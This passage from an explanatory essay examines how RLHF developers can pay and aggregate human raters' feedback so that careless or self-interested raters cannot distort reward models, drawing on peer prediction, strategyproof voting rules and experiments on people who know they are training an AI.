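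Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels a buyer would have to inspect to tell a fully careful rater from a somewhat less careful one. The buyer would need 100 to 500 labels on three preference datasets, even with an ideal test that used the true split of opinion on every question. A fourth dataset, made up mostly of clear-cut comparisons, required far fewer. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, experts would have to recheck a few hundred of them. The company might as well hire the experts as raters, but their labels would need checking too.

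One way around this is to test raters only on questions that nearly everybody answers the same way. In a follow-up paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these gold questions need near-certain answers and must look like ordinary tasks. They find candidates by choosing the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, people had agreed with the model on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. They recommend a few tens to a hundred gold questions, because a small set is vulnerable to raters who try to game the system.

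The paper also includes an experiment with 90 annotators on the platform Prolific, who were checked with both hidden gold questions and instructions such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who passed every check were more accurate on ordinary tasks than those who failed one, and the difference was larger for the hidden questions. This is evidence that hidden questions are better at identifying careless raters than the instructions are, but not that they make anyone more careful.

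Clear-cut questions also take little care to answer. A rater who skims may get them right and still guess on close comparisons, and one who pastes every task into a chatbot would probably answer them correctly too.

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing raters some tasks twice and rewarding consistency. A rater who guesses repeats an answer half the time. In their main calculations, the researchers assume that a careful rater does so 99% of the time, whether or not other people share that rater's taste. In the 5% example, a bonus of about $4.10 would make careful work pay even on questions that split people 70–30, and the buyer would need no expert. The researchers prove that repeats beat expert checks in their model whenever careful raters agree with themselves often enough relative to how often they agree with the expert.

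The proof depends on the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent without reading either one, and would earn slightly more than a careful rater. Swapping the order of the answers would catch raters who always click on the left, but not those who judge by length.

### Thresholds and sliding scales

However the buyer measures care, the measurement has to determine pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a binary contract, which pays a bonus if the rater's score passes a threshold, with a linear contract, which pays in proportion to the score. They ask how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it could see care directly. If raters are indifferent to risk, a linear contract leaves no shortfall, because even a single check can carry a large enough payment. If raters dislike risk, the company has to compensate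 them for it, and the shortfall shrinks with the number of checks, n, at these rates:

linear: 1 / (I × n)

binary: 1 / √(I × n × log n)

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about the rater's care. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 1,000 reduces the shortfall to a tenth under a linear contract, but only to about a quarter under a binary one. The paper also proves that no contract can improve on the linear rate.

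The threshold does worse because raters adjust to it. Suppose a rater labels 2,000 comparisons, of which 100 are gold questions, and earns $300 for getting at least 80 of those right. A fully careful rater, who is right 90% of the time, is almost certain to pass. A rater who guesses on one label in ten saves $20 worth of effort and still passes about 96% of the time, so the expected bonus falls by only about $11. More gold questions make the test more precise, but the rater can then let accuracy fall closer to 80% with little risk of failing.

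An earlier analysis by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii favoured threshold bonuses, but it let workers choose only among a fixed set of effort levels, so nobody could slack off slightly. Both results describe what happens as the number of checks grows, so they don't show which contract is better for a rater who faces only 20 checks.

### Paying raters for agreement

A buyer who has no known correct labels can compare raters with one another, most simply by paying them when they agree. But this can reward raters for misreporting, as in this example from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), applied here to chatbot answers instead of products. Half of the answers are sound and half are flawed. A careful rater finds a sound answer acceptable 85% of the time and a flawed one 45% of the time, or 65% overall. A rater who finds an answer unacceptable should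 still expect another rater to accept it with a probability of 54%. If raters are paid only for agreement, this rater can expect to earn more by calling the answer acceptable.

Paying raters for agreement also penalizes them for reporting minority preferences. If everyone knows that 70% of raters prefer A, those who prefer B earn more by choosing A. If they all did so, the data would show unanimous support for A. The fitted gap between the two scores, which is 0.85 with honest votes, would then grow without limit, and the reward model would contain no information about the disagreement.

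Miller and colleagues call their remedy peer prediction. The buyer converts each report into a forecast of what another rater will report. In the example, "acceptable" becomes a forecast of a 71% chance that the other rater will accept the answer, and "unacceptable" becomes a forecast of 54%. The buyer then scores the forecast, for instance by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to the other rater's actual report. A rater who finds the answer unacceptable believes the probability is 54%, so an honest report scores −0.69 on average and a false one −0.75. Raters don't need to do any mathematics, but they have to trust the buyer's calculations and expect other raters to be honest.

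The buyer can multiply the scores that set payments to make careful work worthwhile, and add a constant to keep payments positive, but this can be expensive. In the example, careful work scores only 0.024 points more than marking every answer acceptable without reading it, so compensating a rater for $0.10 worth of care requires paying about $4.15 a point. If no payment may fall below zero, the average payment is about $2.50 a label, compared with $0.225 for gold questions. Miller and colleagues suggest that raters could pay a deposit or settle the payments among themselves, but people who earn a few cents per task may not agree to either.

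The buyer also has to know in advance how often raters accept sound and flawed answers, and has to model groups with different tastes separately. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised a method that doesn't require this knowledge. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

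where the average is a geometric mean, and accurate predictions earn further points. If people predict that 20% will choose B and 30% do, B earns ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, while A earns ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who prefers B expects B to be more common than other people predict, so they expect answering B to earn points. Prelec proves that truthful answers maximise the expected score even for people who believe they are in the minority. His original proof needs many respondents with shared background beliefs. The second question also adds time to a task that may pay very little.

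Both methods reward honesty only if others are honest. If everyone else calls every answer acceptable, a rater in the peer prediction scheme scores best by doing the same. All of them then score −0.34 without reading anything, better than the −0.63 average for honest work. A researcher commenting on the blog post *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (2010) argued that any scheme that scores people only on one another's reports has this problem. If everyone expects everyone else to give a certain answer, it is in each person's interest to give it too, even if nobody believes it.

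Later mechanisms pay raters less for giving the same answer to every task. In a design by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013), a rater gains a point for agreeing with another rater on the same task and loses a point if their answers on two different tasks match. If both raters always say "acceptable", they gain one point and lose one, so they earn nothing.

| Average points per task in the example | Honest report of "unacceptable" | Saying "acceptable" instead | Everyone careful and honest | Everyone says "acceptable" unread |
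|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point per match | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Peer prediction, logarithmic score | −0.69 | −0.75 | −0.63 | −0.34 |
| Matches on the same task minus matches on different tasks | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0 |

Raters can still earn money from a low-effort rule that gives different labels on different tasks. If they all pick the longer of two answers, which they can do without conspiring, their labels always match on the same task and match about half the time on different tasks. This earns 0.5 points a task, about six times the average for honest raters in the table.

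Ordinary chatbot users aren't paid for their choices, and a developer can't insert gold questions or repeats into their conversations. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) suggests showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time and one user picks it 60% of the time, the method rates that user as 50% attentive. The developer then trains only on labels from the more attentive users. But someone who reads every answer and simply likes the weaker model's style also looks careless, so this filter can discard an honest minority view, just as paying raters for agreement can suppress one.

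### Motives larger than the bonus

These payments are meant to outweigh the effort of rating carefully, but a rater who wants the system to turn out a certain way may have much more at stake than that effort. Miller and colleagues note that a buyer can raise the payments enough to offset an outside motive, but only if the motive is no larger than a limit chosen in advance. Higher payments may also draw more effort from raters than the labels are worth.

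If 5% of questions are gold questions and each correct answer to one earns a $5 bonus, a careful rater who reports the opposite of their judgment lowers their chance of a correct answer from 90% to 10%. This costs them an average of 0.05 × 0.80 × $5, or $0.20 per label, so a rater who would benefit by more than that from a false label gains by lying. If a false label were worth $50 to the rater, the bonus would have to be $1,250 to offset it. Few crowd raters have enough influence over an outcome to have such a motive, since a one-in-a-million chance of changing an outcome worth $10,000 is worth only a cent. Experts who write rubrics are more likely to have one, and the buyer is less likely to have a known answer to check their criteria against.

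Even a large bonus for answering gold questions correctly may not stop a rater with a stake from slanting labels. Gold questions need answers that nearly everyone accepts, and the rater may want to slant only the labels on contested questions. Such a rater can answer every gold question honestly and still collect the full bonus. Repeating tasks to check consistency doesn't help, because a rater who slants labels can be as consistent as an honest one. Comparing raters with their peers can backfire if most of them share the motive, as lawyers marking a model's legal drafts might. An honest lawyer would then lose money for disagreeing with colleagues who slant their labels.

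## Models of raters who want to steer the system

A developer who can't pay raters enough to outweigh their stake in the system can instead change how it combines their feedback. The aim is to find a strategyproof rule, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. Economists have long studied such rules for elections and committees, and AI researchers now apply this theory to training. In their models, raters misreport whenever doing so brings the trained system closer to what they want.

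### Averages and medians

Suppose five raters help set how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal settings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If everyone reports honestly and the developer takes the average, the setting is 5. The rater who wants 8 can raise the average to 5.4 by reporting 10. If the developer takes the median (the middle report) instead, reporting 10 changes nothing, because 5 is still in the middle. This rater could move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would move it further from 8.

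The other raters can exaggerate too. If all five exaggerate as far as it helps them, they report 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, and the average returns to 5. The lies cancel out here, but they don't always. If four raters want 2 and one wants 8, the honest average is 3.2. By reporting 0, the four can bring it down to 2 even if the fifth reports 10.

The median works only if raters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has one ideal setting and likes the result less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. But some raters might want the chatbot to either answer medical questions fully or refuse them, because they think half-answers are the most dangerous. If the rater whose ideal is 8 would therefore rather have 4 than 5, they gain by falsely reporting 0, which lowers the median from 5 to 4.

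Raters who choose between two answers can't give an extreme score, but they can still exaggerate. Someone who would honestly pick one answer 70% of the time can pick it every time, which looks like a much stronger preference.

### The voting rule inside preference learning

Developers who fit one reward model to many people's choices are implicitly using a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning when a random rater compares it with each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, conditions that real training meets only roughly.

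A Borda count can reward misreporting. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 prefer them in the order B, A, C.

| Average share of comparisons won | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| B's 40 supporters put A last | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| A's 60 supporters also put B last | 60% | 40% | 50% |

B's supporters can make B win by pretending to like A less than C. More than 20 of them have to lie, because each liar lowers A's score by only half a percentage point. The trick can also backfire. If the two camps were equal in size and both did it, C would tie with A and B, even though everybody prefers both of them to C.

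With only two answers, a Borda count is a majority vote, and a rater can do no better than vote for the one they prefer. A third answer creates an incentive to lie, because the rater can help their favorite by ranking the third answer above a rival they think is better.

A Borda count also gives little weight to how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The few who need the grants badly need information about them, but the reward model learns to give that information a low score, even though nobody has lied.

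### How much harm one rater can do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study k raters who each label a fixed set of n comparisons. Each rater values answers according to private weights on known features, and the developer wants the model with the highest average value to the raters. Raters care only about what the final model does, and they may label as if they had any weights they choose.

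One of their examples has two raters and two features, which we can call accuracy and warmth. The first rater cares only about accuracy and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both, while answer B scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A's total value is 1 and B's is ¾, so the developer picks A. But the first rater can pretend to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it. This cancels the second rater's preference, so the developer picks B. The first rater's value rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0.

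In a more extreme example, one liar among k raters lowers the average value from near its maximum to near zero by claiming to love a feature that nobody cares about. The lie works because the liar claims a preference k − 1 times as strong as anyone else's, so with 101 raters, one person offsets the other 100. This particular lie would fail if the developer gave every rater's preferences the same total strength, so the example is better evidence against trusting the strength that raters claim than against RLHF in general.

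Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that making a rule strategyproof can reduce the total value raters get from its choices. They rely on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting rules that don't involve chance. Any such rule that is strategyproof must either always follow the same voter or have at most two outcomes it can ever choose. Suppose a rule always follows the first of 100 raters, who values answer A at 1 and answer B at just under 1. The other 99 value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. The rule picks A, which has a total value of about 1, while B has a total value of nearly 100.

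Following a randomly chosen rater doesn't solve this. Each rater might have a different favourite while all share a second choice they like nearly as much. In the worst case, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the achievable value. Raters with similar tastes would lose far less.

### A median for every feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by narrowing the problem. Their algorithm estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. Apart from constants and logarithms, the guarantees are:

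most a rater can gain by lying: κ × √(d/n)

shortfall from the best model: √(d/k) + κ* × k × √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features. The factors κ and κ* are larger when a rater's comparisons give little information about what the possible models (for κ) or the best model (for κ*) would do. A rater can still gain a little by lying because the developer has to estimate the weights. With perfect estimates, the rule would be exactly strategyproof.

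Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the possible gain from lying. Adding raters shrinks one part of the shortfall but increases the other. To double the number of raters without increasing the second part, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many labels in total.

These guarantees assume that the model can set every feature independently. If it can, the rule amounts to a majority vote on whether each feature should go up or down, and nobody gains by voting against their own wishes. The accuracy-and-warmth example violates this assumption because no available answer is both as accurate as B and as warm as A. Chatbot answers involve many trade-offs like this, such as between brevity and thoroughness.

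The shortfall formula also depends on the median being close to the average, which is reasonable only if opinion is fairly symmetric. Suppose 80 students give Pell Grant information a weight of −1 and 20 give it +10. The average is +1.2 and the median is −1, and recruiting more students in the same proportions won't close the gap. The median resists exaggeration because it isn't affected by how far a report lies from the middle, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect a minority's genuine and urgent need.

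### Letting a random rater decide

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study questions with two possible answers, for which more rules are strategyproof. They assume that a rater's value is a sum over all the questions the model will face. They prove that settling each question by a vote is then strategyproof, provided that an extra vote for an answer never hurts it. One such rule follows a randomly chosen rater on each question. A rater's answer matters only if that rater is picked, and in that case they do best by having answered truthfully. This holds even if raters don't know their chances of being picked, as long as their answers can't affect those chances.

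Ordinary RLHF is close to this rule. If the training questions match those users later ask, it has the same expected effect on each person's welfare as following a random rater on every question. Nobody gains by lying if raters always choose the answer they prefer. But the Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters sometimes choose the other answer, and a rater can then gain by choosing the preferred answer every time. That counts as misreporting in these models, though many people would consider it decisive rather than dishonest.

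This appears to conflict with the Borda result because the two papers describe different uses of the feedback. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that picks each of two answers about as often as the raters did. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider training that searches many answers for the one with the highest score, which gives raters a reason to push a rival answer down the ranking. Raters' incentive to lie therefore depends partly on how the developer uses the reward model.

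The worst-case loss under the random-rater rule has no limit, and it again arises when a few people care intensely and the majority mildly disagrees. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much this matters using real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The rule lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare in all four datasets. However, the researchers inferred the strength of people's preferences from their choices, which may not show how badly someone needs a particular answer. Some of the 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers ended up worse off than they would have been with a model that chose at random.

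### Charging for influence

Rules that take account of strong preferences can still be strategyproof if participants pay for influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that share one model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city. Each group tells the provider what it values and how many members it has. If the provider doesn't charge them, nearly every group can gain by misreporting, for instance by understating how much it values the outputs it likes least.

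The remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, a standard principle from auction theory in which each group pays whatever its participation costs the others. In the accuracy-and-warmth example, with value measured in money, the honest first rater pays nothing and is left with ½, because the developer would have picked A for the second rater anyway. If the first rater lies, the second rater loses ½, so the first rater pays ½ for an answer worth ¾ and is left with ¼.

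Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 7B, a small open model, with automated scoring models standing in for the groups. In one test, one group valued harmlessness and the other humour. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or by pretending to dislike what the other group liked. The charges exceeded the gain in every case. The tests confirm that the incentives exist in real language models, but they did not involve people, who might misunderstand the charges or refuse to pay them.

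Calculating the charges exactly takes one extra training run per group, each leaving that group out. The provider can save money by reusing checkpoints from the main run, which weakens the guarantee, or by stopping the extra runs early, which can make some charges negative. This might be practical for five hospitals, but not for 5,000 raters, who would also have to pay the developer instead of earning a wage.

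Groups can also avoid the charges by coordinating their claims. Suppose two groups would each gain 2 from a change and a third group would lose 5. The change should not go ahead. But if each of the first two claims it would gain 6, the change goes ahead and neither pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have been enough.

### Weighting raters by their record

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence itself as the reward. In each round, raters state the probability that answer A is better than answer B, and the developer combines their reports using a weight for each rater. Once customers' experience has shown which answer was better, the developer multiplies each rater's weight by

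1 − α × (average squared error),

where α sets how harshly the rule punishes mistakes. A rater who believes the probability is 60% expects a squared error of 0.24 from saying so and 0.40 from claiming to be certain. Honesty therefore preserves the most weight.

Rules that look similar can reward lying. A follow-up paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), gives the example of a rule that awards full weight for an error of up to 0.2, half for an error of up to 0.5, and none beyond that. Under this rule, the same rater would expect a weight of 0.3 from an honest report and 0.6 from claiming 80%.

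They prove that the combined forecast gradually becomes nearly as good as the best single rater's. With N raters and T rounds, its average squared error exceeds the best rater's by at most 3 × √(ln N / (2T)). This guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of raters and rounds. With 100 raters and weekly rounds for two years, the maximum excess is about 0.45, while always forecasting 50% gives a squared error of only 0.25. Reducing the maximum excess to 0.05 takes about 8,300 rounds. The rule may do much better than its guarantee, but the 2024 simulations that showed it improving used randomly generated raters.

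The developer also has to find out later which raters were right. The 2026 paper switches to tasks where this is possible, such as traffic reports that road sensors can confirm, and acknowledges that ordinary crowd work has no such check.

The other doubtful assumption is that raters want weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people who steer care about what the model does. Such a rater might accept losing some weight to slant their feedback on the few questions that matter to them. What raters want also affects whether the median is strategyproof. Hao and Duan found in 2024 that raters who want the developer to select their own report try to guess where the middle will be instead of reporting their true view.

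### Whether a lie is worth telling

Some lies require almost no knowledge of how the developer combines feedback. A group can overstate its size without knowing anything about the other groups, and a rater whose ratings are averaged with others' only has to guess whether their own view is above or below the average. The Borda trick takes more knowledge, because the rater has to know which rival answer is ahead and which unpopular answer to rank above it. A contractor who sees two answers at a time is unlikely to know either.

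*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule". According to the survey, researchers don't yet know how to design incentives, sampling and aggregation together so that raters can't steer a model towards harmful or partisan behaviour. It also warns that theorems about elections apply imperfectly to chatbots, because a chatbot has a vast range of possible answers and changes while the feedback is coming in. Keeping the rule secret may discourage manipulation, but a developer with a strategyproof rule could publish it, which would let raters and the public see how feedback is counted.

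Even a rater who understands the rule seldom has much influence on the result. In the medical example, reporting 10 instead of 8 moves the average by 0.4 with five raters but by only 0.002 with 1,000. Individual raters have more influence in small pools of experts and on prompts that only one or two people label.

A group of raters can matter even when no individual rater does. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators were not trying to steer the system, but the result shows how often a verdict can depend on whose labels the developer counts.

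Members of a profession can shift the average rating without conspiring. If 300 of 1,000 raters each exaggerate by 2 points in the same direction, they move the average by 0.6. Each has little to gain from exaggerating, so a purely self-interested rater might not bother. But people vote in large elections even though one vote almost never decides the result. Only experiments can show whether raters behave the same way.

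### Attackers and honest partisans

A rater who wants a model to suit them better stops lying when lying no longer helps, but an outside attacker who wants to damage the model may not care about its answers at all. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that research on corrupted data deals with attackers by assuming that somebody has tampered with a limited share of the labels, then containing the damage whatever the motive. This approach works better against a few hostile accounts than in a workforce where nearly everyone slightly distorts their answers.

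A median gives some protection against both. If an attacker replaced the fifth rater in the medical example and could report anything from 0 to 10, the average could fall anywhere between 3.4 and 5.4, but the median would stay between 4 and 5.

Strategyproof rules, which make honesty the raters' best policy, don't help when the raters' true wishes are the problem. Suppose most of the lawyers training a legal chatbot want it to send users to a lawyer more often than users need. A strategyproof rule will record that wish accurately and build it into the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the raters represent the population the model is meant to serve. A developer who hires only lawyers can't assume that, and would do more good by adding some of the lawyers' clients to the pool than by changing the rule for combining feedback.

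## Laboratory experiments with people who know they are training an AI

Most of the models described so far assume that people change their feedback when they care what the AI will do. Researchers have tested this by paying people to play simple games about money while an AI learns from their choices.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that unfair offers make people angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

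In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to split a sum of money, and the receiver has to accept. A dictator who gives money away can't be doing it to avoid a rejection, so economists use the game to measure how much people care about what others earn.

Both games are quite different from comparing two chatbot answers, because the AI learns from demonstrations (what participants do with their own money) instead of ratings. But selfish and generous choices are clearly distinct in these games, so a change in behaviour is easy to see.

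### Turning down money to train a fairer AI

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people from the platform Prolific respond to 24 offers to split $10. Each offer gave the responder between $1 and $6. Half came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would encounter in a follow-up session within a few weeks. In every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 knew about the follow-up session but heard nothing about training.

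The people training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers (those of $3 or less). The reported test result corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations between the groups, which is between what psychologists usually call small (0.2) and medium (0.5). If the training made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike, and people responded to AI proposers much as they did to human ones.

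Participants' real payment was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting every unfair offer cost them about 5 cents on average. Rejecting could also increase their pay later, because the follow-up session paid 15% and an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could be worth an extra 45 cents.

A second experiment removed that motive for some participants. Treiman and colleagues told 107 people that the AI they were training would face others but not them. Another 127 expected to face it themselves, and a control group of 101 heard nothing about training. Both training groups accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group. The difference was about 0.69 standard deviations for people training the AI for others and about 0.62 for people training it for themselves. The small gap between the two training groups could easily be due to chance.

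The researchers wondered whether people trained a fair AI for others hoping they would return the favour. That now seems less likely. According to *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, an article from WashU, the researchers' university, the results were similar when participants believed that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with people who knew they were training an AI. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Across the experiments, people changed their behaviour to train a fair AI whether or not they could benefit from it.

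The researchers also invited participants to play again, this time telling them that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become a habit, although one later session can't show whether the habit would last for months. If it does last, an employer who switched off recording to check whether it had affected staff might see no change and wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

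### How a small change in behaviour can alter the AI

A hypothetical example shows why a modest change in rejections could matter. Suppose a developer trains an AI proposer to keep as much of each $10 as it can. The AI can offer either $2 or $4, and people normally accept 75% of $2 offers and 95% of $4 offers. Offering $2 earns an average of $8 × 0.75 = $6.00 a round, while offering $4 earns $6 × 0.95 = $5.70, so the AI should offer $2.

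Now suppose people accept $2 only 65% of the time while training the AI. In the training data, offering $2 earns an average of only $5.20, so the AI learns to offer $4. If people later go back to their normal behaviour, the developer loses 30 cents a round, while the people who play against the AI get better offers. Whether anyone should correct the data depends on whom the AI is supposed to serve.

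Participants in the 2023 experiments had to guess how the AI would learn. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would reject more offers if they knew the AI was learning to maximise its own earnings than if they thought it was learning what people consider fair. A developer's description of the training method could therefore influence the data, even if the method stayed the same.

### Habit, calculation or the feeling of being watched

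The participants changed their behaviour, but they may not have done so to steer the AI. Somebody who rejected low offers only to teach the AI should have started accepting them again once there was no AI to teach. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

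The webcam picture could also explain part of the effect in the 2023 experiments. Only people training the AI saw it, and they may have stood up for fairness because they felt watched. A control group that saw the same picture, with a message that the researchers were recording choices for their archive, would have helped to separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of knowing that one is training an AI.

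Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested whether people were calculating their own gain in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* In three experiments, some participants trained an AI responder that would later answer proposals from them or from other participants. Someone who will later make proposals to the AI has a selfish reason to teach it to accept low offers. A proposer dividing $10 can keep $9 if the AI has learned to accept $1, but only $6 if it rejects anything below $4.

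People who expected to face the AI themselves would therefore have earned more by accepting unfair offers, both immediately and in the follow-up session, but participants rejected such offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI.

This is good evidence that participants weren't simply trying to earn as much as possible, but weaker evidence that they acted without thinking, because someone could decide after careful thought that an AI should refuse unfair offers. Either way, they don't resemble the raters in the models of strategyproof rules, who work out which report will benefit them most.

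### Dictators who might be paid as receivers

In the experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool, only some participants knew they were training an AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (2022), Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval told all participants about the training and varied who would bear the consequences.

In the experiment, 322 students in Frankfurt were put in pairs. Both students in a pair first did the same tedious task, looking for sequences in grids of zeros and ones, so that neither had a better claim to the money they would split. One of them then became the dictator and made 30 choices, each between two ways to split money with the other student. One of the two, the selfish option, always gave the dictator at least as much as the alternative.

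A machine-learning algorithm used the dictator's 30 choices to predict what the dictator would choose in a 31st game. The researchers paid both players for this prediction and for one of the 30 choices, drawn at random, so the prediction counted as much toward their pay as all 30 choices together. Participants earned about €13 on average for a 45-minute session.

The table shows how often dictators chose the selfish option. The last column covers only games where one option was better for the dictator and the other for the receiver.

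| What the algorithm's decisions affected | Dictators | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more game for the same pair | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The same pair and a future pair | 34 | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| Both pairs, and the dictator also gets half of the future dictator's pay | 30 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Both pairs, and the dictator also gets half of the future dictator's or the future receiver's pay, at random | 31 | 58.7% | 48.4% |
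| The same pair only, but dictator and receiver may swap their pay from the 31st game | 32 | 63.9% | 58.2% |

Dictators who knew that their choices would affect a future pair were about as selfish as those whose choices affected only their own pair. But the groups were small, so a modest effect is still possible. Across all games, the difference is compatible with anything from a 7-point fall in selfish choices to a 9-point rise.

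Giving dictators half of the future dictator's pay also made no clear difference, although it gave them another reason to train a selfish algorithm. Even without that money, the selfish option paid them at least as much as the alternative, and they still rejected it in more than a quarter of their choices. They decided faster with the extra money, taking 9.9 seconds per choice instead of 11.9.

When dictators might instead get half of the future receiver's pay, their selfish choices fell from 73% to 48% in games with conflicting interests, and they took about 41% longer to decide across all games.

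Some of this is ordinary self-interest, since people who may be paid as receivers have a reason to treat receivers well. If a split gives D to the dictator and R to the receiver, the dictator's expected pay from training the algorithm to choose such splits is

D + D + ½ × ½ × (D + R) = 2.25D + 0.25R.

The two Ds are the dictator's pay from their own choice and from the 31st game. The rest is half of either the future dictator's pay or the future receiver's pay, with equal chances of each. A dictator who cared only about money would put 10% of the weight on the receiver's pay, because it has a weight of 0.25 out of a total of 2.5.

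Klockmann and colleagues estimated how much weight the dictators put on the receiver's payoff. The risk of being paid as a receiver raised this weight by 29 percentage points in games where the dictator earned less than the receiver, and by 16 points in games where the dictator earned more. Judging by the reported margins of error, self-interest probably doesn't account for all of the 29-point rise, but it might account for most or all of the 16-point rise.

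The researchers' other evidence comes from the dictators who might swap pay within their own pair. By the same calculation, these dictators had a selfish reason to put 25% of the weight on the receiver's pay, yet they made selfish choices more often than the dictators who had a reason to put only 10% on it (58% versus 48% in games with conflicting interests). This suggests that a risk shared with people in the future made dictators think about more than their own pay. However, after a correction for the number of comparisons, the difference passed only a lenient test of statistical significance.

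Klockmann and colleagues compare their result to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own position in it. A developer might try something similar with raters who have a stake, such as asking lawyers to judge a legal chatbot's answers as if they could turn out to be the client. But the dictators in the experiment had a real 50% chance of being paid as receivers, while the lawyers would know they were not the client.

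### When other people's choices train the algorithm too

In these games, one person usually supplied all the data for the pair's own algorithm. AI systems normally learn from many people, so *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used the same 30 games to study how people behave when their choices have less influence on the algorithm. Each dictator supplied all, half or 1% of the data for an algorithm. The 34 dictators who trained an algorithm for their own pair alone also make up the first row of the earlier table.

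| Whose choices trained the algorithm, and for whom | Dictators | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator alone, for their own pair | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The dictator alone, for another pair | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% |
| The dictator and one other, for both their pairs | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| The dictator and 99 others, for the dictator's pair | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% |

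When a dictator's choices made up only 1% of the data, selfish choices rose by 9 points across all games and by 14 points in games with conflicting interests. Chance alone would produce differences this large about two or three times in a hundred.

Dictators with little influence may have been more selfish because they expected less money from the algorithm's decision and tried to make up for it in their own choices. The group that trained an algorithm for another pair provides a check on this explanation. Their data had no effect on their own pay from the algorithm, yet they were about as generous as dictators who trained an algorithm for themselves. They were also noticeably less selfish than the dictators who supplied 1% of the data, who also had almost no influence over their own pay from the algorithm. These two groups differed mainly in how much their choices mattered to somebody else.

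In *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*, the journal version of the study, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) conclude that being one of many contributors gives people an excuse to be selfish. They say neither the change in incentives nor the effect on other pairs explains the result.

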